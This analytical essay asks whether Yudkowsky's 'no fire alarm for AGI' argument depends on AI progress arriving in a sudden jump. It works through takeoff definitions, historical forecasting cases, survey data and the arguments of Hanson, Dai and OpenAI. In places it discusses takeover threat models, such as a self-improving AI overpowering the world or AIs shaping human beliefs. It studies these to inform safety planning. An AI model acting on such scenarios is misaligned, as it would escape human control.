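# Whether the no-fire-alarm argument for AGI depends on discontinuous takeoff

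## The argument and the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers think it could cause a catastrophe, and they study alignment, the problem of getting such a system to act as people intend. In October 2017 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on when this work should start. He took the danger as given and concluded that people will not openly agree that it is time to act until an AGI is running, so anyone who waits for that agreement will almost certainly wait too long.

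The argument may seem to depend on AGI arriving in a sudden leap, since a gradual approach would seem to give people plenty to notice. If it does, evidence that AI is improving smoothly rebuts it, and waiting for a clearer sign may be reasonable. Otherwise, even very regular progress does not refute it.

Yudkowsky was writing for people who held a particular view: AGI is so far off that nobody can do useful work on its safety yet, and the sensible course is to wait. Waiting, he pointed out, commits them to a further belief, that some later event will show AGI to be near and that everyone will then know it is all right to begin. Nobody had given a convincing account of what the event would be, how many years it would leave, or which projects should start only then. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in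 thirty years, people would start thinking about it today, and they would want to see a schedule from anyone who proposed to do nothing for now. (He also cited three research agendas, as evidence that there was already work to do.)

The essay gives no date for AGI. When MIRI announced it in a newsletter that month, it reprinted a passage saying that after the next breakthrough, nobody will know how many more breakthroughs AGI requires, just as nobody knew before. The phrase was still in use in July 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz titled an issue of his AI newsletter *AI #178: A Fire Alarm For General Intelligence*.

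### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Most people would say it works by giving evidence of fire, but he thinks it is rather poor evidence. He could not remember ever leaving a building on an alarm and finding a fire, and smoke from under a door is a better sign. Yet people leave when an alarm rings, while groups will often sit in a room that is filling with smoke, as a well-known 1968 experiment found. Once the alarm rings, nobody risks looking foolish by walking out, whereas a person who sees smoke still has to wonder what the others will think of someone who runs.

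A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, serves mainly to make it common knowledge that it is time to act on a danger and that doing so is socially acceptable, rather than to inform people of the danger.

He suggests a way for people to check which of the two they are missing. Someone who thinks AGI has even odds of arriving within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, can imagine that everyone else on Earth has the same estimate and agrees on the right policy for such odds. This doesn't change the odds, so if the hesitation goes away, it was mostly about what other people thought.

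Many readers have missed this and taken the essay to mean only that nobody can predict rapid progress before it is too late. Matthew Barnett complained of this misreading in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) and pointed to the line in which Yudkowsky says that there may well be smoke. Yudkowsky expects that people will always be able to argue about the smoke. The difference bears directly on the question of jumps, because an argument that AGI will take everyone by surprise does seem to require something surprising to happen, while an argument about embarrassment and disagreement does not obviously require it.

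### Takeoff, smoothness and speed

Takeoff usually means the rise of AI to human-level ability and far past it, together with what happens to the world along the way. Barnett collected about a dozen definitions of its varieties, which are not consistent with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He calls the takeoff fast if that takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A rise from human level to superintelligence in eighteen months would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be slow or fast by Christiano's, depending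 on what the economy had been doing beforehand.

Treating speed and smoothness as separate questions clears up much of the confusion. Speed is how long the rise in capability takes, and smoothness is how closely that rise follows what past progress would have led people to expect. The textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes smoothness as a measure of surprise. A continuous takeoff stays close to the earlier trend, while a discontinuity is a jump far above it. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If a quantity has been growing by one point a year and a single invention adds thirty points, that is a thirty-year discontinuity.

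Progress can be both smooth and very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it, and estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, which came mainly from software work, that length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it grows more than a thousandfold in six years, yet METR (2026) describes the trend as smooth. Barnett had made the same point with an older case in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). One family of image generators went from poor black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones in late 2018, though no single paper improved greatly on the one before.

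The height of the world's tallest structures, one of 37 technological trends in Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), rose in jumps but extremely slowly overall. The record took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres tall, and four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century. At the earlier average pace, a little over a millimetre a year, Djoser's extra fifty metres alone would have taken more than forty thousand years. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

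Much of the writing on AI uses "slow" to mean "smooth". The LessWrong writer Raemon objected to this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, partly because a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps to develop better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously uses it for that work until near the end. Raemon holds this only as a weak expectation, but it is reason enough not to assume that a smooth takeoff would take decades.

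Whether progress looks smooth depends on what one plots. Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic illustrates this. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when one first flew the 1,600 or so miles without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing times therefore has a large jump, though the performance of aeroplanes may have had none. Yudkowsky made a related point in a debate with Christiano, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He argued that progress can look gradual afterwards, to people who know which quantity to graph, even if it did not look gradual at the time. A trend can warn people only if they are watching it and have some idea of what it means for them.

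### Four claims in one argument

Yudkowsky's argument contains several claims that could be true or false independently of one another. They are easier to discuss with names:

- The sign claim: no undeniable sign that AGI is near will come before AGI itself.
- The common-knowledge claim: it will not become common knowledge, before AGI, that acting on the danger is due and acceptable.
- The response claim: no adequate action will come in time, meaning before the point of no return, after which action can no longer prevent the catastrophe.
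- The act-now claim: people should therefore start work now and not wait for an alarm.

The common-knowledge claim does not follow from the sign claim, as Yudkowsky's own account of fire alarms shows. A fire alarm is weak evidence of fire, but people leave the building when it rings because they all treat it as the signal to leave. In principle, a society could agree to treat some AI milestone the same way, even if the milestone proved very little. Yudkowsky thinks this will not happen. He says that anyone who proposes such an alarm will find that the next person to propose one says something completely different. That may be right, but it is a prediction about whether people can agree, and it needs its own support.

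The response claim does not follow from the common-knowledge claim. Grace (2021) is agnostic about whether there will be a fire alarm for AGI, and doubts that fire alarms are how people usually escape danger. On her account, evidence and discussion build up, and a few people raise the problem early despite the embarrassment, which makes it less embarrassing for others to follow. She accepts that fear of looking scared slows this process, and she is not confident that it will be enough for AI. But if she is right that people still act, though slowly, the common-knowledge claim could be true and the response claim false. The reverse could also happen, with everyone openly agreeing that action is due but then doing too little or starting after the point of no return.

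Unlike the other three claims, the act-now claim is advice. Even if the others are true, they give no reason to start today unless some useful work is available today and worth doing, which is presumably why Yudkowsky cited research agendas. Someone could also accept the advice while rejecting his whole account of fire alarms, because it has some support that doesn't depend on the other claims. In Russell's spaceship example, everyone knows and accepts the landing date, so the alarm has in effect already rung, and it still makes sense to begin thirty years ahead.

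### Three ways to depend on a jump

The claim that the argument "depends on discontinuity" could mean that Yudkowsky assumes a jump, explicitly or tacitly. We can call this dependence by assumption. A careful reading of the essay's premises should settle whether he makes that assumption.

It could also mean that the conclusion is false without a jump, so that if AI improves smoothly, either an alarm will sound or people will act in time without one. This dependence by necessity is a fact about the world. One plausible scenario in which AI improves smoothly and no alarm sounds is enough to show that the common-knowledge claim does not depend on a jump in this way. An argument can have one kind of dependence without the other, because writers sometimes make assumptions their conclusions don't need, or overlook ones they do.

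The weakest meaning is that a jump makes the conclusion more likely, though it might be true anyway. Call this dependence by degree. Write C for whichever claim is in question, J for a future with a jump and S for a smooth one. Dependence by necessity says that P(C | S), the probability of the claim given a smooth rise, is zero. Dependence by degree says only that P(C | S) is lower than P(C | J). Since the future will be one or the other, the overall probability is

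P(C) = P(C | J) × P(J) + P(C | S) × P(S).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the response claim has a 95% chance of being true if there is a jump and a 60% chance if there is not. Someone who thinks a jump and a smooth rise are equally likely should then give the claim a 77.5% chance. If new measurements of AI progress make that person 90% confident of a smooth rise, the claim's probability drops to 63.5%, which is lower but still more likely than not.

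There is no reason to expect the same answer for all four claims. The shape of the curve may have little effect on whether people can argue about a sign. But whether they act before the point of no return must depend a good deal on how much time they have, and so on the speed of takeoff. A claim about acting in time could seem to depend on smoothness only because many people call a smooth takeoff slow.

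## What the 2017 essay assumes about the pace of progress

Yudkowsky never says in the essay that AI will advance in jumps. Most of his premises are about how badly people forecast technology, which they can do whether progress is sudden or gradual. But in a few passages he pictures AGI arriving suddenly, and his conclusion that waiting means waiting too long also depends on an unstated assumption about what happens after AGI.

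### Inventors who misjudged their own work

According to Yudkowsky, a technology often seems decades away five years before it appears, even to the people who will build it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others, but he oversaw the first such reaction three years later.

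The Wright story holds up, but the number of years in it is uncertain. The story comes from Wright's speech to the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, which *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces. In another account, Wright recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime, and Time magazine reports that he said a thousand years. Whatever his exact words, he was discouraged at the time. The 1901 glider had disappointed the brothers, and they left Kitty Hawk doubting that they would ever resume their experiments, even though they had just broken the distance record for gliding.

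The brothers no longer trusted the published tables of air pressure on wings, so they built a small wind tunnel. That winter, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, they tested more than a hundred surfaces in it and tabulated the results for about fifty. The work that followed Wright's estimate seems to have gone step by step, yet the estimate was 25 times too long. An inventor can therefore badly misjudge the timing even when progress is gradual.

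The Fermi story is weaker evidence. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, tells it more fully. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, raised it with Fermi through a colleague, Isidor Rabi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When asked what he meant, he called it a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

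The dialogue comes from Szilard, who told it many years later. In his telling, Fermi was estimating the chance that splitting uranium releases neutrons and so makes a chain reaction possible. Nobody had yet measured this, and it is a question about physics, not about how long an invention will take. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, in their 1986 history of the reaction to fission, date the "Nuts!" to about 1 February 1939. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and that month Fermi reconsidered and agreed to delay publishing. He may never have been so doubtful. His collaborator Herbert Anderson recalls, on a history site of AIP, the American Institute of Physics, that Fermi thought extra neutrons quite likely and designed an experiment to look for them straight away. (Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi spoke of fifty years in 1940, but admits that he did not keep the citation.)

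Szilard is a better example of a jump causing a mistake. In the last days of 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he could not find an element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission that month, and by late January he had cabled London to disregard the request. Badash and colleagues explain that the optimists about atomic energy had been hoping to make known processes more efficient, and that no one foresaw a new phenomenon like fission.

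A few chosen cases cannot show how often inventors misjudge how far away an invention is, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Wright had this experience during gradual progress, and Szilard had it just before a sudden discovery.

### What outsiders can see

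Yudkowsky's next premise is that the people who know most determine when a technology arrives, while everyone else judges by what they themselves know. John Lienhard, of the University of Houston, describes an aeronautics journal from January 1903 that was full of excitement about the prospect of flight. It did not cover the work of the Wrights, who would fly that December. Many people did not know about their success even afterwards. The brothers flew often near Dayton in 1904 and 1905 and avoided reporters, though Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, blames the public's ignorance on the press's disbelief rather than secrecy.

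This premise requires a gap in knowledge between the leading project and outsiders, which can exist without a jump in ability. If outsiders always learn of the project's work a year late, smooth progress still looks smooth to them, and they miss only the most recent year. Smooth progress looks like a jump if the project hides several years of work and then reveals it all at once.

Yudkowsky gives "a significant chunk" of probability to a scenario in which there is little sign of AGI outside a Manhattan Project until the equivalent of Hiroshima. He favours it because it is simple, and a more elaborate story has more details that could be false. This is the most sudden future in the essay, but it is sudden because the project is secret. For the physicists inside the original project, the bomb came at the end of a long series of steps.

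The secrecy also began later than the comparison suggests. American newspapers wrote about atomic explosives throughout 1939. At a meeting of the American Physical Society that April, physicists argued over whether a fission explosion could wreck the country for miles around a laboratory. Niels Bohr said that in theory it could, but earlier that month he had dismissed the idea of a bomb because separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. American scientists did not censor themselves effectively until mid-1940. For well over a year, the evidence was public and experts disagreed about it, which fits Yudkowsky's general account of arguable smoke better than the scenario he named after the bomb.

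Yudkowsky also argues that researchers overestimate the work remaining because they judge it by the tools they have. He once asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field could previously do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. He compares these researchers to Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of energy from atoms "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that Rutherford limited this to the means and knowledge of the day. Rutherford was therefore more careful than the quotation alone suggests, but an estimate with that limit is of little help in predicting what people will be able to do ten years later. Of all Yudkowsky's premises, this one is the most compatible with smooth progress, because it describes tools that get better every year.

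### Whether experts have a model

Yudkowsky assumes that most people who confidently say AGI is far off have no model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems then scored between 50% and 60% on these, and the panellist expected them to stay below 80%. A few months later, a new result reached about 70%. Yudkowsky inferred that people who cannot say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be sure what it will be unable to do in ten.

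He also cites a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would outperform people. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group answered the same question about every occupation, and its combined forecast reached 50% at 122 years. (Yudkowsky, writing a year after the survey, gives 44 and 121.) Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, he concluded that the respondents were giving numbers they had no way to estimate, guided partly by what sounded respectable.

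The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The second group was asked about all occupations only after giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Anyone trying to be consistent would put "all occupations" later still. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the gap exceeded sixty years in all three rounds of the survey, though they do not know why. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

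Another comparison from the 2023 round supports Yudkowsky better than the one he chose. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for particular years. The two formats are logically equivalent, but for the question about tasks, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group's 34 years away.

Experts could give bad answers to surveys even if AI progress were smooth. But smooth progress would also make it easier for them to have a good model of the field, which counts against Yudkowsky. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues point out that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, although nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. Similarly, an insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year but has a good idea how many will. The panellists may therefore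 have had a reasonable sense of how fast AI was moving as a whole, even if they could not name a feat it was sure not to achieve soon.

Forecasts about a year ahead have since turned out fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. But even short-term forecasts can go out of date quickly. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. By 8 May, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

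AGI itself is much harder to date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts on that panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power give earlier dates, centred on the 2030s. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. That has held up rather well so far, even though forecasters now have a much better record of the trend than he had.

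### How long the wait appears to be

Yudkowsky forecasts that people will remain about as uncertain about AGI's timing as they were in 2017 until very near its arrival, because after each breakthrough nobody will know how many more are needed. If the essay assumes discontinuous progress without saying so, the assumption seems most likely to be in this forecast.

Suppose AGI requires a single insight, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone has it. The expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. After ten years without success it is still 20 years, because past failures do not change next year's odds. The chance of success within the next five years is always 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23%. So even just before the discovery, well-informed people would still expect to wait 20 years, without having made an error. If this one insight takes AI from far below human ability to AGI, progress is about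 as lumpy as it could be.

Suppose instead that AGI takes twenty steps of a year each, and that everyone knows this. The wait shrinks by a year every year, and with one step left everyone can see that AGI is a year away. Making the steps unpredictable changes little. If each takes a year on average but could come at any moment, the standard deviation of the total wait is √20, or about four and a half years. When five steps remain, the standard deviation of the remaining wait is a little over two years. People can therefore still estimate when AGI will arrive, even if each breakthrough is unpredictable, as long as there are many of them and people can count how many are left.

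The number of steps may instead be unknown. If every step is the same size and takes exactly a year, AI improves at a perfectly even pace. If each step also has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last one needed, the probability that AGI takes exactly *n* steps is 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected number remaining is 20 at every point before the end. This is the same result as with the single insight, even though progress here has no jumps.

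The result depends on what people believe at the start. If they think AGI is equally likely to take any number of steps from 1 to 40, after *k* steps without AGI they expect (41 − *k*)/2 more. The table shows the expected wait, in years, in a world where AGI actually arrives at the end of year 20.

| Years passed | One insight, 1 in 20 each year | Twenty known steps | Unknown number, each step 1 in 20 to be the last | Unknown number, 1 to 40 equally likely |
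|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 11 |

In the last column people do learn something as the years go by, yet with one year to go they still expect eleven.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can therefore last even if progress is smooth, but only if people don't know where AGI lies on whatever scale they are using. A driver with an accurate speedometer still can't say when he will reach a town if he doesn't know how far away it is.

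Smooth progress can make this ignorance less serious, however, partly because exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, and two people disagree by a factor of a hundred about the length AGI requires. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so their dates differ by less than four years. They would have to disagree about something else, such as whether task length is the right measure, to be decades apart.

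A scale with a visible end also helps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of abrupt jumps. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks between 88% and 97% of the time by 2030. Anyone who thought AGI only required doing such tasks could watch it approach. But the standard was minimally sufficient quality, and AGI also has to do work that isn't text-based, so people could still disagree widely about how much is left.

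The forecast that uncertainty will last is therefore stronger the more progress comes in jumps. If AGI is a single insight away, people can't judge how close it is by counting steps. The forecast can fail if progress is smooth, provided that people come to agree on what to measure and roughly where AGI lies on that scale.

### The gradual ending in the essay

Yudkowsky considers a gradual approach to AGI. He imagines a flood of papers in which AI systems master fundamental and frightening abilities at an increasing pace. Even people who consider themselves sober sceptics might then suggest that AGI is perhaps fifteen years away, and very late in the process it might become acceptable to say ten. He still expects others to object that they don't know how to build AGI and that laypeople have no idea how much tinkering the current systems need. He offers the story as a concrete illustration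 and thinks it too specific to be likely. He predicts that there will be no sign everyone accepts, however the details turn out.

The sign claim and the common-knowledge claim largely do not depend on discontinuous takeoff, because Yudkowsky assumes a visible build-up and still predicts dispute. He gives reasons for this, such as people discounting an AI achievement once they know how it works, without mentioning how fast or how evenly the achievements arrive.

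Some of his details suggest more abrupt progress, though. In the last years or months before AGI, his imagined sceptics can still point out that no AI holds a truly sensible conversation. Elsewhere he lists what would convince leading researchers that AGI is near, including an AI that seems pretty smart in conversation. He treats this as equivalent to AGI having already arrived, so he does not allow for years in which machines talk well without being AGI. Unless ChatGPT was already AGI, such a period began with its release in 2022. He also pictures the average researcher still seeing an enormous, distant challenge when all the pieces of AGI except the last are in place. That is easiest to imagine if the machine does little until it is complete.

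If AI abilities arrive one at a time, the public will see more evidence of approaching AGI, and see it for longer, than Yudkowsky seems to have expected. Underestimating this evidence weakens his argument only if more evidence leads to agreement, which he denies.

### What happens after AGI

Elsewhere, Yudkowsky has argued that AI could improve itself very rapidly. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he held that a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected gains to spread among many competitors. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he analyzed self-improvement in terms of returns on investment. An AI that is good at designing AI can use its gains to improve itself further, so the pace of progress depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. He took the evolution of the human brain as evidence that the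 returns could be large.

None of this is among the premises of the fire alarm essay, which are about what people will know and say *before* AGI. A reader can reject self-improvement altogether and still accept the essay's points about Wright, the survey or the unknown number of steps.

But rapid change after AGI does matter to Yudkowsky's conclusion. He predicts that there will be no fire alarm other than a running AGI, which leaves open that a running AGI would be one. That alarm comes too late only if there is little time between the first AGI and the point of no return, or if the point of no return comes first. Yudkowsky takes this for granted, and refers to the arrival of AGI as "the end". Someone could accept everything he says about forecasting but think that the first AGIs would be expensive, clumsy and easy to contain for twenty years. That person could expect no alarm before AGI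 and still expect people to act in time.

Many AI researchers expect a longer interval than he seems to. In both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of machines outperforming them at every task. In 2023, the median for within thirty years was 60%. These answers are only a rough guide to the point of no return, since AI might be beyond human control without being vastly better than humans. The response claim therefore needs an assumption about time that the sign and common-knowledge claims do not. Either a jump or a fast enough smooth rise would satisfy it.

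## The case that gradual progress would raise the alarm in time

Some critics think Yudkowsky's argument fails unless AI takes a sudden leap. If progress is gradual, they expect people to notice problems while there is still time to fix them, without needing an early start or an alarm.

### Hanson's case for waiting

In August 2017, two months before Yudkowsky published his essay, Robin Hanson wrote that the "foom" scenario still seemed to be the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that point. In this scenario, a small team's AI improves itself so quickly that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together.

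Hanson thought that most other ways of losing control of an AI would be a problem for its builders. Companies and governments are already far more powerful than any individual, but the people who run them have reason to keep them under control. When those people fail, everyone else can turn to the law, competition, social norms and politics. An AI that outgrew all of those would have to be safe from the start. For any less powerful AI, Hanson asked why we shouldn't mostly wait and deal with the problems later.

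Hanson gave more reasons for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He argued that people who wait will know more, that the resources they save will grow, and that they will have concrete designs to look at, which he thinks useful work on future problems usually requires. He said it would have been silly to ask people in the year 1000 to start work on nuclear war or social media addiction, because it makes sense to build up a field of experts only shortly before anyone needs them. With AI, he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late.

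Hanson thinks that whether it is safe to wait depends on how "lumpy" progress is. If AGI will arrive all at once, two centuries from now on average, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, and he agrees that this is high enough to justify doing something now. If it instead requires a great many small advances, it will not arrive in five years when the expected wait is two centuries. He thinks progress usually comes in small advances, and cites locomotives, whose best performance rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

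Hanson's argument counts against the act-now claim but hardly affects the common-knowledge claim, because it does not need everyone to agree on a sign. It works if the people who build and use AI notice particular faults and repair them. Hanson also worries that if people raise the alarm decades early, the public may have learned to treat it as scaremongering by the time the problem is acute, which supports Yudkowsky.

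Smooth progress is also a reason to wait only while AGI is far away. In 2019 Hanson thought it was at least a century off, and said he would be very surprised to hear any researcher with broad experience of AI claim that the field was almost there. Researchers now say similar things. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that machine intelligence was starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways. If Pachocki is even roughly right, then by Hanson's own rule that people should build a field shortly before they need it, they should build this one now.

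### Urgency without a sudden takeoff

Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, drafted a reply to Hanson in the same month and posted it later as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. It lists four reasons to hurry that do not require foom:

- Property rights may not protect people from AIs far more capable than they are, even if no single AI dominates the others.
- Giving an AI the right values is an extra constraint on its design, and probably an expensive one. If the first human-level AIs lack those values, AIs that have them may never catch up.
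- AIs will control a growing share of the economy. This may be slow by their standards and quick by ours, leaving people little time to solve the problem.
- By the time everyone can see that the problem is hard, superintelligent AI may be close, and it may be able to change what people believe and value.

Competition over cost can cause harm even if progress is perfectly smooth. If unsafe AIs are always slightly cheaper to run, they can take over one market after another without any single day looking like an emergency. Persuasion by AIs threatens the alarm itself, because people would have to reach agreement while AIs were influencing their beliefs. But the argument about persuasion assumes that superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI, so it requires a fast takeoff, though not a discontinuous one.

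In the comments, Hanson answered that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources rather than time, so a large push later, when people know more, could achieve more than a small effort now. Other commenters doubted that a late push could make up for lost time. One compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers.

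That formula is only a guess, but it shows how much more work a late start could require. With base-10 logarithms, ten people working for forty years produce 40 × log 10, or 40 units. Producing the same amount in ten years would take 10,000 people, because the logarithm has to be 4. That raises the total work from 400 person-years to 100,000. Hanson would be closer to the truth if the solution were a single breakthrough that any small team might make, because then a thousand independent teams would have a much better chance than one.

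Another comment in the thread argues that even if AI changes quickly, waiting makes sense as long as the warning comes early enough and people can move resources to the problem fast enough. The lead time, between agreement that action is due and the point of no return, must be longer than the response time, which is how long an adequate response takes. Smooth progress may lengthen the lead time, but it doesn't shorten the response time. Dai suspected that the safest approaches to alignment depend on philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, in which case a clear ten-year warning would be nearly useless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much once people had actual systems to study.

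Much of their disagreement was about dates. Dai quoted an interview in which Paul Christiano gave human labour about a 15% chance of being obsolete within ten years and about a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these numbers crazy and said he would happily bet against them. But Dai pointed out that Christiano thought the work was urgent even though he did not think foom very likely. Someone can therefore accept the act-now claim because of timing alone, without expecting a jump.

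Another argument for acting now works even if a jump is possible but unlikely. One commenter reasoned that if gradual progress would attract ten times as much money later, today's donors should fund preparation for a jump, since later donors can cover the gradual case. On this view, someone who thinks a jump has a 50% chance has good reason to start early, despite an equal chance of getting plenty of warning.

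### Changes nobody could miss

The most direct statement that Yudkowsky's argument needs a jump comes from a comment on LessWrong. Its writer thinks that intuitions like his are "very heavily built around the notion of rapid takeoff", so rapid that AI becomes massively superintelligent before it has had any major effect on the economy. In a slower takeoff, the commenter expects something like this:

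1. AI changes daily life in ways people cannot miss. It writes better essays than the best undergraduates and does better research than a graduate student, puts people out of work, fills the internet with propaganda and causes controversy in presidential campaigns.
2. The changes go on for long enough that public opinion has time to move.
3. Since most people learn from those around them which issues are worth taking seriously, worry about AI becomes respectable and then normal.
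4. The people who know most about AI grasp how important the moment is, and governments stop sleepwalking.

This is a good argument because it challenges Yudkowsky using his own account of how people behave. He thinks people stay in their seats because nobody else is getting up. But if people copy one another, alarm can spread in the same way as calm, and given enough time, a few early worriers may be enough to start it.

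The essay's writer replied, conceding that the world would not carry on as normal and that people who work on alignment still relied too heavily on the idea of an inattentive world. But he said his own pessimism did not depend on inattention, only on people making bad decisions, which they do constantly, even when they are paying attention.

Another reply said that an attentive public would have to choose between making their lives somewhat worse now and keeping a good situation that might later turn catastrophic. The first option is hard to accept, particularly since people have often ignored such warnings without suffering the catastrophe. Someone answered that catastrophes were sometimes avoided because people had listened, and that here it might be enough for one or a few well-informed actors to listen. If so, the response claim could be false even if the public never agreed.

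The commenter's argument also requires the visible changes to last a good while. In the interview that Dai quoted, Christiano expected that things would be extremely strange for perhaps a few years before human labour became obsolete. He thought people might have doomed themselves one or two years before the end of that period. This would leave some time for opinion to change, but possibly less than one term of government.

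### Releasing AI gradually

AI developers argue that they can help make the transition to AGI gradual by releasing each system as they build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI also warned that the dangers of releasing systems might come to outweigh the benefits, in which case it would change its plans significantly.

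In 2025 OpenAI explicitly linked this policy to whether progress is gradual or discontinuous. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to imagine AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. If AGI arrives that way, developers can only practise for the moment, by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

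The same statement predicted that AI would start to transform the world within a few years, and that the transformed world would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. Such rapid change would hardly allow a comfortable period of adjustment. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one of the institute's staff objected that being able to predict several centuries of change in a few years does not make people safe. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, which summarises a report on AGI safety, warns that accelerating progress could leave very little time to notice problems and react, even though the report assumes that there will be no large jumps.

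Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, complained instead that the statement nudged the company towards releasing its models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer with that policy is waiting for a fire alarm, so Yudkowsky's argument would apply to the people who cite gradual progress as a reason for confidence. They would continue for years while the evidence was disputed.

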